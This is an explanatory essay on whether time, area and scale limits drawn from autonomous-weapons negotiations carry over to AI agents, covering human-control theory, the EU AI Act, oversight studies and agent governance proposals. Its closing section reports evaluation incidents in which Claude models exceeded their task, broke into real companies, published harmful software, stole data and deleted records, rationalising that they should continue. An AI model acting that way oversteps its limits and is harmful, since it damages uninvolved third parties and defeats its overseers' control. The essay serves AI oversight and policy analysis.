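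At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still contained a mandate to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and by 3:30 both had been removed, leaving a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold attributes the earlier weakening of the text to both the United States and Russia, but Russia alone made the reported objections in the last hours. Its head of delegation reportedly said that the delegation had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations.

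The expert group will now continue until 2028 and will recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report. Any state in the group can block that recommendation.

For the limits on time, area and scale, the removal of "prohibitions and restrictions" from the mandate may matter as much as the removal of "negotiate". A political declaration could still contain strict limits that armed forces chose to follow, but the new mandate does not require the instrument to restrict anything. States that want a duration limit will have to win agreement on including one as well as on its wording, starting from a September report that no longer includes the cap on engagements.

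### What armies already do

The talks have also fallen behind the use of these weapons in war. Panama's delegate told the expert group in September that the group had begun as a preventive measure and that the weapons were now in use. Human Rights Watch refers to growing reports of their deployment. 한겨레21 describes Russia and Ukraine as attacking each other with drones that incorporate AI. Both sides have a strong reason to use them, because a drone that needs no radio link keeps working when the enemy jams radio signals.

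The time or distance that a drone flies without such a link does not, however, show how autonomous it is. Consider three flights, with invented figures:

| Flight | Time without a human link | Time spent choosing targets |
|---|---|---|
| A drone flies 900 km to fixed coordinates at 180 km/h | 5 hours | None |
| A pilot picks out a truck, loses the link, and software steers the last 500 m at 100 km/h | 18 seconds | None |
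| A drone searches a district for vehicles that match its target profile | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |

Both sides in Ukraine have used drones of the first two kinds. Neither kind is an autonomous weapon in the sense of the CCW drafts, because a person has chosen the target. The people at the target coordinates may still change during the five-hour flight, a risk that a commander already has to consider when firing at a fixed address.

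The limits are meant to address the 20-minute search. The drone may meet a bus, an ambulance or a farmer's pickup that nobody had in mind at launch, and each new vehicle is another chance of a mistake. A duration limit would therefore have to count the time during which a weapon may select targets. A limit on flight time would ban the long flight to a fixed address but permit the short search over a town.

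## 2018 to 2024: human control in cars and in civilian law

The CCW talks never settled what "meaningful human control" required. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, worked out a general account that engineers and lawmakers could turn into requirements. They thought the idea could apply to any machine that acts on its own, including a car.

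Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven began with the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that people are morally responsible for an action if the mental process behind it can respond to reasons and is their own. A severe phobia can stop someone responding to reasons, for example by keeping them indoors when a neighbour needs rescuing. Brainwashing produces a process that responds to somebody else's reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the theory to processes that include software, sensors and several people, and derived two conditions for human control.

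### Tracking and tracing

Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. The condition concerns what the system would do if the facts were different, so a good record is not enough to meet it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies well, but had learned to look for snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

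The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do, including its possible effects, and understands that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects.

A fatal crash in 2016 illustrates the conditions. A car in autonomous mode misclassified a large white truck ahead as part of the sky, and the driver died. The traffic rules and the driver's safety were both reasons to brake, but the car did not respond to them because of the misclassification. It therefore failed the tracking condition, even though it might have braked correctly for every dark truck it had encountered before.

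The tracing condition held only if someone understood both the car's limits and their own responsibility for them. It would have failed if the engineers knew that the camera could miss a white truck but assumed that the driver would be watching, while the driver accepted responsibility for the car but believed that it could see trucks. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap between a weapon's programmers and the commanders who use it. Such a gap can arise even if everyone acts in good faith.

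On their account, a person may control an autonomous system through an earlier decision if they understood what they were starting. They need not make another decision just before each action. Similarly, drunk drivers may be unable to control their cars, but they are responsible for a crash because they chose to drink. This supports the idea that a judgement made at activation can be enough, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubted that commanders could yet understand autonomous weapons well enough to make that judgement.

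The account also leaves open whose reasons count. For cars, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven choose the traffic rules and some unwritten conventions of the road over the driver's personal interpretation of them. A car that won't exceed the speed limit when its owner is late can therefore be under meaningful human control. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, apply the tracking condition to cars that switch between human and automated driving, such as Teslas with Autopilot. But the two conditions only make disagreements about control more specific and don't resolve them, because two governments that disagree about what is "meaningful" may well disagree about which reasons are "relevant".

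### Where a car may drive itself

Control can also come from changing the surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a car that can't deal safely with pedestrians and cyclists might still be under meaningful human control if it had its own lanes. The 1996 landmine rules similarly relied on fences.

Car engineers use the term "operational design domain" for the conditions under which an automated driving system is designed to work. For example, a manufacturer might design a system to drive only on motorways, below 100 km/h, in dry weather and in daylight. Outside the domain, a human driver is responsible.

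Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, make an explicit domain the first of four properties that a controllable system should have:

- The system has an explicit domain and stays inside it. The domain covers what the system ought to do as well as what it can do.
- People and the software have compatible pictures of the task, the surroundings and each other's limits. A dangerous mismatch occurs if the driver thinks the car is steering while the car treats the driver as in charge.
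- People have both the ability and the authority to control the system. Nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability.
- Records link the system's actions to decisions by people who knew they were responsible for them.

To illustrate these properties, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues imagine a car that can normally complete a whole trip by itself, a feature its manufacturer emphasises in advertising. The driver may let go of the wheel but must stay alert, and the car does not check whether they are. If the car needs help, it shows a message and sounds an alarm. The driver has full authority, because they can brake or steer at any time. But a driver who has stopped paying attention, or who gets the alarm a second before a collision, lacks the ability to use that authority. Under the third property, the manufacturer cannot then place all the responsibility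 on the driver.

Robotaxis depend even more on the domain because they have no driver. Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers only within the service area the company has set for each city. If one meets a situation it cannot handle, it has to stop safely or get help from remote staff.

A domain of this kind restricts area much as the proposals for weapons do, but it treats time differently. It may specify the hours of the day when a car can drive itself without limiting how long the car runs. A robotaxi can work from morning until night without anyone deciding again to let it continue. This is defensible because the car's designers judged a type of road in certain conditions, whereas a commander who activates a weapon judges a particular place at a particular time. The designers' judgement remains valid in the tenth hour if those conditions still hold.

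The car must also be able to recognise when it is leaving its domain. This is easy for a boundary on a map, and engineers already use geofencing software to keep vehicles inside one. Fog is harder to detect as a boundary because it can thicken gradually. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues expect the moral boundaries to remain blurred, and want people to decide when a system should depart from them. A duration limit is most useful when a system cannot reliably detect that its circumstances have changed, because the limit depends only on elapsed time.

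### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's 2024 AI Act regulates "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them "during the period in which they are in use". Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies and override its output. They must also be able to interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

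Article 14 sets no time limit. It requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context, but does not specify how often a person must check the system or when it must stop if nobody does. A provider could add a timer. In the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, one of the Act's recitals (its opening explanatory paragraphs) calls, where appropriate, for built-in constraints that the system cannot override. The CCW draft of December 2025 had a similar safeguard, under which a weapon could not significantly change its own mission parameters.

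Under Article 14, overseers should also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that this bias is hard to prove in a particular decision. Investigators would need to know what an unbiased overseer would have decided, and in hiring, for example, people disagree about what a fair decision is. The paper concludes that, for now, expert testimony is the only workable way to prove the bias.

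The requirements do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product. Most systems on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Cars fall under separate vehicle legislation, so Article 14 does not apply directly to robotaxis.

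The Act has stricter rules for live facial recognition, which police may not use in public places, with some exceptions, as Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) explains. When police may use it, Article 5(2) requires safeguards, in particular "temporal, geographic and personal limitations", according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*. This provision has applied since 2 February 2025, and the 2026 amendments did not change its wording.

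A court or an independent authority must specifically authorise each use, normally in advance, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 35*. Police may start without permission only when a case is too urgent to wait. The authority may grant permission only if the use is limited to the period, area and people strictly necessary, according to the text published by the compliance firm Prighter. If the authority refuses an urgent request, the police must stop immediately and delete the data and results.

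For example, a judge might let police search for one missing child at one railway station for 48 hours. The police would have to ask again for a third day. Like the ICRC's proposals, the Act sets no maximum number of hours. But it provides a procedure for setting a limit in each case, which the ICRC's proposals lack, and it gives the final decision to someone other than the user.

Another reason the Act limits how long a search can last is that the cameras scan everyone who walks past, even when they work perfectly. If 20,000 people use the station each day, a 48-hour search scans about 40,000 faces, counting repeat visits, and a month-long search scans about 600,000. The longer search is 15 times as intrusive, even if the judge's reasons for allowing it are as sound on day 30 as on day 1. The ICRC, by contrast, wants time limits on weapons largely because the user's original judgement becomes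 outdated.

The "personal" limitation restricts whom the police may look for, so it resembles a target profile more than a scale limit. The Act also requires two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, except in law enforcement where EU or national law considers this requirement disproportionate.

### Whether human overseers catch errors

Oversight rules rest on the assumption that people who review a system's work will notice its errors. Green (2021) examined this assumption in 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. The evidence suggested that people could not do what most of these policies expected. Green warned that such policies create a false sense of security and help vendors and agencies avoid accountability. Before a government agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to show evidence that its proposed oversight works, and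 then to submit its justification to democratic public review.

Later studies examined whether people could oversee more capable AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two experiments in which people judged the output of an AI system they knew was usually right. In one, participants checked long answers from GPT-4 by searching online, and some also received research guidance from GPT-4. The paper concludes that giving such judges meaningful help was not straightforward.

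An experiment with a coding agent comes closer to the situation of someone who returns at the end of a run. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 participants to complete programming tasks with the agent's help. Each participant encountered three kinds of result:

- The agent's code was correct.
- The code contained a "silent" defect that passed the automatic checks.
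- The code contained a defect that made the checks visibly fail.

Participants readily recognised faulty work when the checks failed. But they often missed the silent defects, even when highly confident in their judgement. Some ran only generic checks that could not have revealed the problem. Others saw evidence of the defect and misinterpreted it.

Dissanayake and colleagues had first interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One said that once the system was doing a good job, "then I become mindless". Another started checking properly again only after an AI cited an article that did not exist. Some had decided that a task was not worth checking, which may be reasonable when little is at stake. Others realised only afterwards that they had stopped paying attention.

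Reports from real use suggest the same thing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving AI agents and users' files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request gave them too little information. For example, some requests showed a short command that ran a script, but not what the script did. Some reports involved both problems. Because the reports cover only cases that went wrong, they do not show how often review prevents harm.

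*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that people who keep approving an agent's requests may be acting out of habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver, so frequent approval does not show that they trust the agent.

Systems that seem equally good can also need very different amounts of checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. The paper also cites a survey of 86 AI systems in use, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Since most of these systems already returned to a person often, the quality of each check mattered a great deal.

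This evidence has limits. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks, and that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI in their work. A developer who knows a project well may notice things a volunteer would miss, or may be too busy to look. Still, laboratory participants probably had fewer distractions than someone returning to an agent's work at the end of a long day.

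### What a cap needs from the person it brings back

A duration limit can stop a machine or return the decision to a person. A landmine's self-destruct timer only needs to stop the mine. A limit on an AI agent's run may only pause it until the user presses "continue". If the user does this by habit, like the person in Horowitz and Scharre's example who presses a button whenever a light goes on, the limit delays the agent by a few seconds and produces a record that a human approved the work.

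Shorter runs do not necessarily solve this problem. As an invented example, suppose an agent makes a mistake at the start of a ten-hour run, and one careful review at the end has a 60% chance of catching it. If the user instead reviews the work every half hour, each of the 20 reviews needs only about a 4.5% chance of catching the mistake to match that (1 − 0.955²⁰ ≈ 60%). Frequent reviews therefore look better, especially as they may catch the mistake before it does much harm.

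However, the calculation assumes that each review is an independent chance to find the mistake. A user who runs the same generic test 20 times will probably miss the same silent defect 20 times. Users also get tired and may eventually turn the requests off, as many did in the incidents involving files, so a very short limit can leave them with less oversight than a longer one.

The experiment with the coding agent suggests that people need better evidence when they return. The agent could present the results of tests written for the particular task, or list the files it intends to delete. *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes that requests for permission should also show whether an action can be undone, since a user can be less careful about a change that is easy to reverse.

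An organisation can apply Green's proposal to such a limit by planting known errors in an agent's work and counting how many the reviewers find. If the reviewers miss most of the errors, cutting the agent's run from four hours to two will probably achieve little. The organisation would do better to give reviewers different evidence, or to rely on restrictions that work even when nobody is paying attention, such as withholding permission to delete files.

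## 2023 to 2026: limits proposed and used for AI agents

The limits on AI agents so far come mostly from research papers, voluntary guidance and settings that companies build into their products. Most restrict what an agent can access. A few restrict how long it may work or how many actions it may take, and specific numbers are rare.

### A time-out until someone reviews the work

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, published by OpenAI in 2023 (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues), contains an early proposal for a duration limit. It suggests that a company running an agent could make it "time out" periodically and stop until a human has reviewed its work and authorised it to continue.

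Shavit and colleagues have a narrower purpose than the ICRC. They want to prevent accidents when agents run unsupervised for longer than anyone intended. If a shopkeeper tells an agent to reorder stock whenever the price drops, then forgets about it, a time-out ends the buying. The ICRC also wants a limit when the user intends a long operation, because the user's original judgement becomes outdated.

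The paper offers the time-out as one possible "best practice", and says companies must weigh the reduced risk against the lost usefulness. The paper is not binding and suggests no interval. The model's developer, the company that deploys the agent, or the user could set the limit.

Shavit and colleagues also observe that rare errors add up over a long sequence of actions. They use this to argue for better testing, though it could also support a cap on the number of actions. The closest they come to a scale limit is an automatic shutdown modelled on stock-market circuit breakers, which halt trading after a steep fall in prices. A sudden influx of new jobs from unknown accounts might trigger the shutdown.

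Shavit and colleagues say that some actions, such as a large financial transfer, should require the user's approval, and that others should be impossible for the agent. Because an agent might email a person and persuade them to take a forbidden action, they recommend restricting its contact with the outside world to monitored channels. They also want users to be able to shut down an agent along with any other agents it has started. A time-out would need to apply to those agents too, or they could keep running after the main agent had stopped.

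The paper mentions weapons once, suggesting that it may be prudent to prevent agents from controlling them. It does not discuss the limits that states were negotiating for autonomous weapons.

### Opposition to full autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) refers to weapons more directly. The four researchers, from the AI company Hugging Face, argue that the risks to people grow as users give up more control. They divide agents into five levels. At the lowest level, a model's output doesn't affect what the program does next. At the fourth, the model chooses which of the developer's functions to run and when to stop. At the highest, it writes and runs new code.

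Mitchell and colleagues then judge how greater autonomy affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. They expect it to increase both the benefits and the risks for efficiency. They expect safety risks to grow because actions that are harmless separately can combine in harmful ways, and because an agent that writes its own code can create processes that its guardrails do not cover. They find no clear benefit in full autonomy. These are judgements based on product descriptions and earlier research, not measurements of how often agents at each level cause harm.

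"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" opposes systems that write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints". Every coding agent writes and runs code, but one that can do so only on an isolated test server still works within constraints. The definition therefore depends on what an agent is permitted to do, not on how long it runs. An agent that calls a fixed set of functions for a month is only semi-autonomous, while one that writes and runs an unrestricted script is fully autonomous even if it finishes in ten seconds.

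Mitchell and colleagues call autonomous weapons perhaps the most controversial autonomous systems. They cite two reports on governing them, one of which Roff co-wrote after the 2016 paper with Moyes. They describe a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared several warning systems and discovered the error.

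The false alarm is a good argument for having people check before an irreversible action. It doesn't support a duration limit, because the danger was that someone would act on one false reading, however briefly the system had been running. The paper recommends reliable ways to override an agent, clear boundaries on its operation, and ways to verify that it stays within them. It doesn't propose a cap on time or on the number of actions.

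*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) also cites work on the ethics of autonomous weapons, including an article that defends developing them. So people who write about agents know the weapons literature, but they have used it mainly to warn about losing human control. The ICRC's proposal to limit duration, area and scale has had little visible influence on them.

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang rank agents by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They do not oppose any of these levels. An approver hears from the agent only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs permission. An observer can read the agent's activity logs but can intervene only by pressing an emergency off switch.

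Users who act as approvers may specify in advance when the agent must ask for approval. They could make it ask after every hour or every hundredth action, although the framework prescribes neither. According to *Defining AI Agents*, agents already plan and act over extended periods when their users are consultants, and over long periods when their users are observers. The framework doesn't limit these periods. Feng, McDonald and Zhang leave open how to stop approvals from becoming meaningless.

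### Credentials that expire

Computer security offers a more practical way to limit agents. An agent needs credentials, such as a password or a digital token, to use an email account or a payment system. An agent with the user's password can do everything the user can for as long as the password works.

South and colleagues' *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes giving an agent its own digital authorisation. A website that receives it can check that it is dealing with an AI agent, which person the agent is acting for, and whether that person has permitted the specific action. The website can then refuse any action that the person has not permitted. The paper compares this to how people already let a calendar application read their appointments. Existing authorisations of that kind often expire, so the same mechanism can also limit how long an agent may act.

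According to a survey of such designs, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a properly limited authorisation restricts which resources an agent can use, what it can do with them, the time, the purpose and whether the agent may pass its authority on. For example, a shop might limit an agent's access, time and number of actions in one permission by letting it refund up to twenty of this week's orders, at no more than £50 each, until six o'clock.

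Researchers have also designed ways to enforce such limits. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system called MiniScope, in which an intermediary handles the agent's requests for each session and never shows the agent a reusable credential. Another system, Bounded Agents, gives the agent budgets and records what it has already done, so that the system can reject forbidden combinations of actions. For example, an agent may have good reasons both to read a customer file and to send an email outside the company, but sending the email after reading the file could leak the file. A budget for actions is the closest counterpart to a cap on a weapon's engagements.

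*Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks* (2026) presents a design in which sample permissions last one or two hours. These figures illustrate how the system works, and nobody has to adopt them.

When a credential expires, an agent loses the access it provided but can keep running. For example, if the token for the payment system expires after an hour, the agent can still edit files. Software can also renew a token automatically, without a person's decision. Expiry therefore works as a duration limit only if it covers everything consequential that the agent can do and a person has to approve renewal.

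### What governments and companies have adopted

Singapore published a governance framework for AI agents on 22 January 2026. The government's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), calls it the first in the world to include a comprehensive guide for businesses that deploy agents. The framework recommends limiting agents' autonomy and their access to tools and data, and requiring human approval at "significant checkpoints". IMDA, the agency that wrote it, says the risk of an agent's actions depends partly on their scope and on whether they can be reversed.

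Whether an agent reaches a checkpoint depends on what it is about to do, so it might reach three in a minute or none all day. The announcement gives no number of hours or actions. It uses the phrase "meaningful human control", which Article 36 made prominent in the weapons debate, but does not mention weapons. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance is voluntary, although organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

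Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued interim guidance in August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems did things nobody had authorised or intended. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) summarises the guidance for businesses. An organisation should first decide how much autonomy an agent needs, because a mistake or a hijacking can do more damage when the agent acts more freely. It should not rely on the model's built-in safety features. Other measures include a sandbox (an isolated environment for the agent to work in), a separate identity for each agent and a kill switch. Unlike a time-out, a kill switch works only if someone notices that something is wrong. Formal guidance will replace the interim version.

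Two other British regulators have begun work that could produce firmer duties. The Information Commission's Office opened a six-week call for evidence on agents in October 2026 and will use it to write guidance and a statutory code on data protection (Neely, *AI agents*, 2026). In November the Financial Conduct Authority set out its expectations of financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). An agent that arranges loans, payments or investments could bring its developer under existing financial regulation (Business Quarter, *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI*, 2026). That regulation would not in itself cap the length of an agent's run.

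Microsoft published a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for consultation in September 2026. The code covers only the company's in-house AI (BNN Bloomberg, *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*, 2026), and Microsoft has a separate code for its customers. The draft will guide the development of models from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). THE Journal reported that the draft ranks human control above finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

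Those requirements would support other limits, because a time-out is useless if an agent finds a way around it. But they concern how a model should behave once a limit exists, and do not specify how long a run should be.

Microsoft's code for customers already applies, through the contracts under which they buy its AI services. It requires customers to put "strong technical controls" on the decisions and actions of their applications, including applications that act autonomously. The code binds far more companies than the draft would, but each customer has to work out what counts as strong.

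| Proposal or rule | Limit on time | Limit on access | Limit on number of actions | Figure | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit and colleagues | Periodic time-out | Yes | None | None | Nobody |
| Mitchell and colleagues | None | No code beyond set constraints | None | None | Nobody |
| *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* | Only if the user sets one | Only if the user sets one | Only if the user sets one | None | Nobody |
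| *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* | Possible through expiry | Yes | None | None | Nobody |
| Singapore's framework | None announced | Yes | None announced | None announced | Nobody; voluntary |
| NCSC's interim guidance | None reported | Sandbox | None reported | None reported | Nobody; guidance |
| Microsoft's draft code | None reported | Models must respect restrictions | None reported | None reported | Microsoft, once final |
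| Microsoft's customer code | None specified | "Strong technical controls" | None specified | None specified | Customers, by contract |

Access limits are probably more common because organisations already have systems for setting them. A company that decides which employees may open the payroll database can decide the same for an agent. Such a company has had little reason to limit how many hours an employee may work on a file before someone looks at it.

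### How long agents run in practice

The most detailed public figures on how long agents run come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). Anthropic analysed whole interactive sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent. It also sampled 998,481 tool calls, the individual actions of agents that other companies had built on its models, but it could see these only one at a time. Claude classified the tool calls, for example by how risky they were and whether a human seemed to be involved.

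Anthropic measured "turns" in Claude Code. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it. A turn is close to a run, although a user who has not switched on automatic approval may also approve individual actions within it.

Most turns were short, with a median of about 45 seconds, but the longest ones were getting longer. In late September 2025, one turn in a thousand lasted more than about 25 minutes, and by early January 2026 that threshold had passed 45 minutes. The threshold declined somewhat from mid-January, perhaps because the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday to more tightly defined work.

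A time-out after one hour would therefore have interrupted fewer than one in a thousand turns at the January peak. But the figures cover only interactive sessions with one product, most of them in software engineering. They may leave out scheduled work like Holloran's, in which a computer starts the agent while nobody is at the keyboard.

The long turns grew steadily and did not jump when Anthropic released new models. The company concludes that how long agents worked depended not only on their ability but also on users learning to trust them with more ambitious tasks. It cites an estimate by METR, a research group that tests AI systems, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison is loose, because METR's figure measures how long a human would need and the agent might be much faster. It nevertheless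 sees a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them.

Experience also changed how people supervised the agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

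Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action beforehand, as beginners do, to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but Anthropic also notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. The reasons for interrupting do not show which explanation is right. The most common were to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) and to stop an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Neither figure shows how often users caught or missed a harmful action.

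Claude Code also stopped on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of these stops it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11% it sought approval before acting. Such stops bring a person back only when the model detects its own uncertainty, so they don't catch mistakes it makes confidently.

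In the sample of tool calls, humans appeared to supervise harder work less often. They were involved in some way in 87% of the calls for the simplest tasks but only 67% of those for highly complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

About 8,000 calls in the sample (0.8%) appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that average rate, an agent making 300 calls in a run would take two or three irreversible actions. The real distribution is surely uneven, because most actions of an agent that answers customers may be irreversible, while a coding agent may take no irreversible actions in a week.

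A later Anthropic study of about 400,000 interactive sessions between October 2025 and April 2026 reports that Claude Code users had come to spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. This shows how far agents had become part of ordinary work, but not how much of that time the agents worked unsupervised.

### The case against caps

Anthropic uses its findings to argue against mandatory forms of oversight. It thinks requiring humans to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It would prefer regulators to ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in light rules, but its point about constant approval is consistent with evidence that people stop paying attention to repeated requests.

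A time-out is much less intrusive than approving every action. With a one-hour limit, the user has to return at most once an hour. People who want agents to work in their absence have better objections to it.

If the developer at the online shop starts a five-hour run at six in the evening, the code could be ready at eleven that night. Under a two-hour limit, the agent stops at eight and, if the developer returns at nine the next morning, sits idle for 13 hours. It then works until eleven, stops again for review and finishes after noon.

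Stopping can also leave a task half done. Shavit and colleagues give the example of an agent that is arranging a meeting of five people and stops after inviting two. They suggest that the agent prepare a fallback in advance, such as a message telling those two that the meeting may not take place. Preparing a safe way to stop becomes harder as tasks become more complicated, and may require another agent.

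A third difficulty is that hours are a poor measure of how much an agent does. Anthropic offers a fast mode for one of its models that produces output 2.5 times as quickly, and an agent can run several others in parallel. Ten agents running at once do ten hours of work before a one-hour limit takes effect. To limit the amount of work, a company would have to count actions or spending instead.

Supporters of caps can answer the complaint about long tasks by saying that a cap is renewable. The time-out that Shavit and colleagues proposed allows a ten-hour task, because the agent resumes as soon as a person has reviewed its work, but reviewing and waiting take time. For an overnight run, the developer could set a limit of 15 hours and withhold permission to change the live shop or send messages until the morning.

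Renewal works only if the reviewer does more than press "continue" out of habit. Requiring the developer to read the code first would restore the protection but also bring back most of the delay. Shavit and colleagues suggest minimum review times as a possible remedy for hurried approvals of high-stakes actions, but leave open whether they would work.

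## Which of the three limits carry over to AI agents

The same limits may not suit a mine and a coding agent, even though both act after a person has stopped paying attention. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy* (Crootof, 2018) explains that comparisons have already misled people about autonomous weapons.

Lawyers usually compared autonomous weapons either to ordinary weapons or to soldiers, and each comparison leads to different law. States regulate what a weapon can do, but they regulate soldiers through training and punishment. A soldier must be able to tell a fighter from a civilian, while a rifle only has to be something a person can aim properly. The choice of comparison can therefore settle whether an autonomous weapon is lawful before anyone examines how it works.

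Crootof found that both sides of the debate over a ban switched between comparing autonomous weapons to soldiers and comparing them to other weapons. Supporters of a ban compared them to soldiers when they objected that a machine cannot show mercy, and to other weapons when they argued that states could ban them. Opponents compared them to weapons that people could use lawfully, and then to soldiers who would never get tired or angry.

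People can easily make the same mistake with AI agents. Someone who thinks of an agent as an employee will find it absurd to stop it every hour, while someone who thinks of it as a sea mine will find it reckless to let it run overnight. Crootof also warns that people tend to picture a new machine as a single object, although an autonomous weapon might be a network of sensors and launchers, or malware that copies itself. Similarly, a company can run one agent or several hundred.

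Crootof still thinks comparisons are useful if people choose them to suit the question. A court could treat a self-driving truck as a vehicle when applying a speed limit, and as a driver or employee when deciding who pays for a crash. By that standard, each limit should be tested separately, by asking whether the reason for imposing it on weapons also applies to agents.

### Four security tests that reached real companies

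Some of the best evidence comes from accidents. In 2026 Anthropic discovered that its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. Its detailed assessment, published in September, covers four incidents and seven runs. The runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours each, with no human taking part.

The models had to break into a machine belonging to a fictional company and find hidden information. Their instructions stated they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. The instructions did not limit where the models could look.

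- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository that programmers use worldwide. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one of them leaked login details that the model used to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as the invented one and attacked it, downloading users' data and deleting records. Four separate runs made this mistake.
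- An unreleased research model lost contact with its target, went looking for it and broke into an unrelated system.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut itself off from its target. It tried eight times in all to abandon the task, using a command that did not work, and broke into a third party's machine.

Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), treated the incidents mainly as operational failures. The models' written reasoning had described the real internet as part of a simulation, and Anthropic took this at face value. By September, Anthropic thought this had been a mistake. It concluded that the models had tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been willing to do harm to finish a narrow task.

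The incidents are weak evidence of how often ordinary agents misbehave, because these models were instructed to attack something and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public products. But the records list each action the models took, so we can ask what a limit would have changed.

### Duration

The ICRC wants to limit how long a weapon operates partly because the user's judgement at activation becomes outdated. This can happen to an agent's user too. The research model's target was a machine that shut down automatically after 24 hours, but nobody had given the agent the same time limit. The person who started the run had made a judgement based on there being a target, and after a day the target was no longer running.

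In the Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 incidents, the judgement was wrong from the start because the connection was open all along. A longer run gave the mistake more chances to have consequences, though it did not make the judgement more outdated. One Opus 4.7 run worked on its intended target for about 1,800 actions before it found the real company.

Suppose the testers had stopped each run after 1,000 actions:

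| Run | What happened, by action number | Effect of stopping at action 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about 1,880 actions | Reached the internet at 30; published harmful software at around 1,400 | Prevents the publication, but not earlier attempts to open accounts and obtain money |
| Research model, about 1,330 actions | Found its target gone at 486; attacked outside systems from 772 | Too late |
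| Opus 4.7, about 2,070 actions | Found and attacked the real company from 1,816 | Prevents the attack |

The figure of 1,000 is arbitrary, and a cap of 2,000 would not have prevented any of this. Any cap would also have worked only if a tester read the record before letting the run continue.

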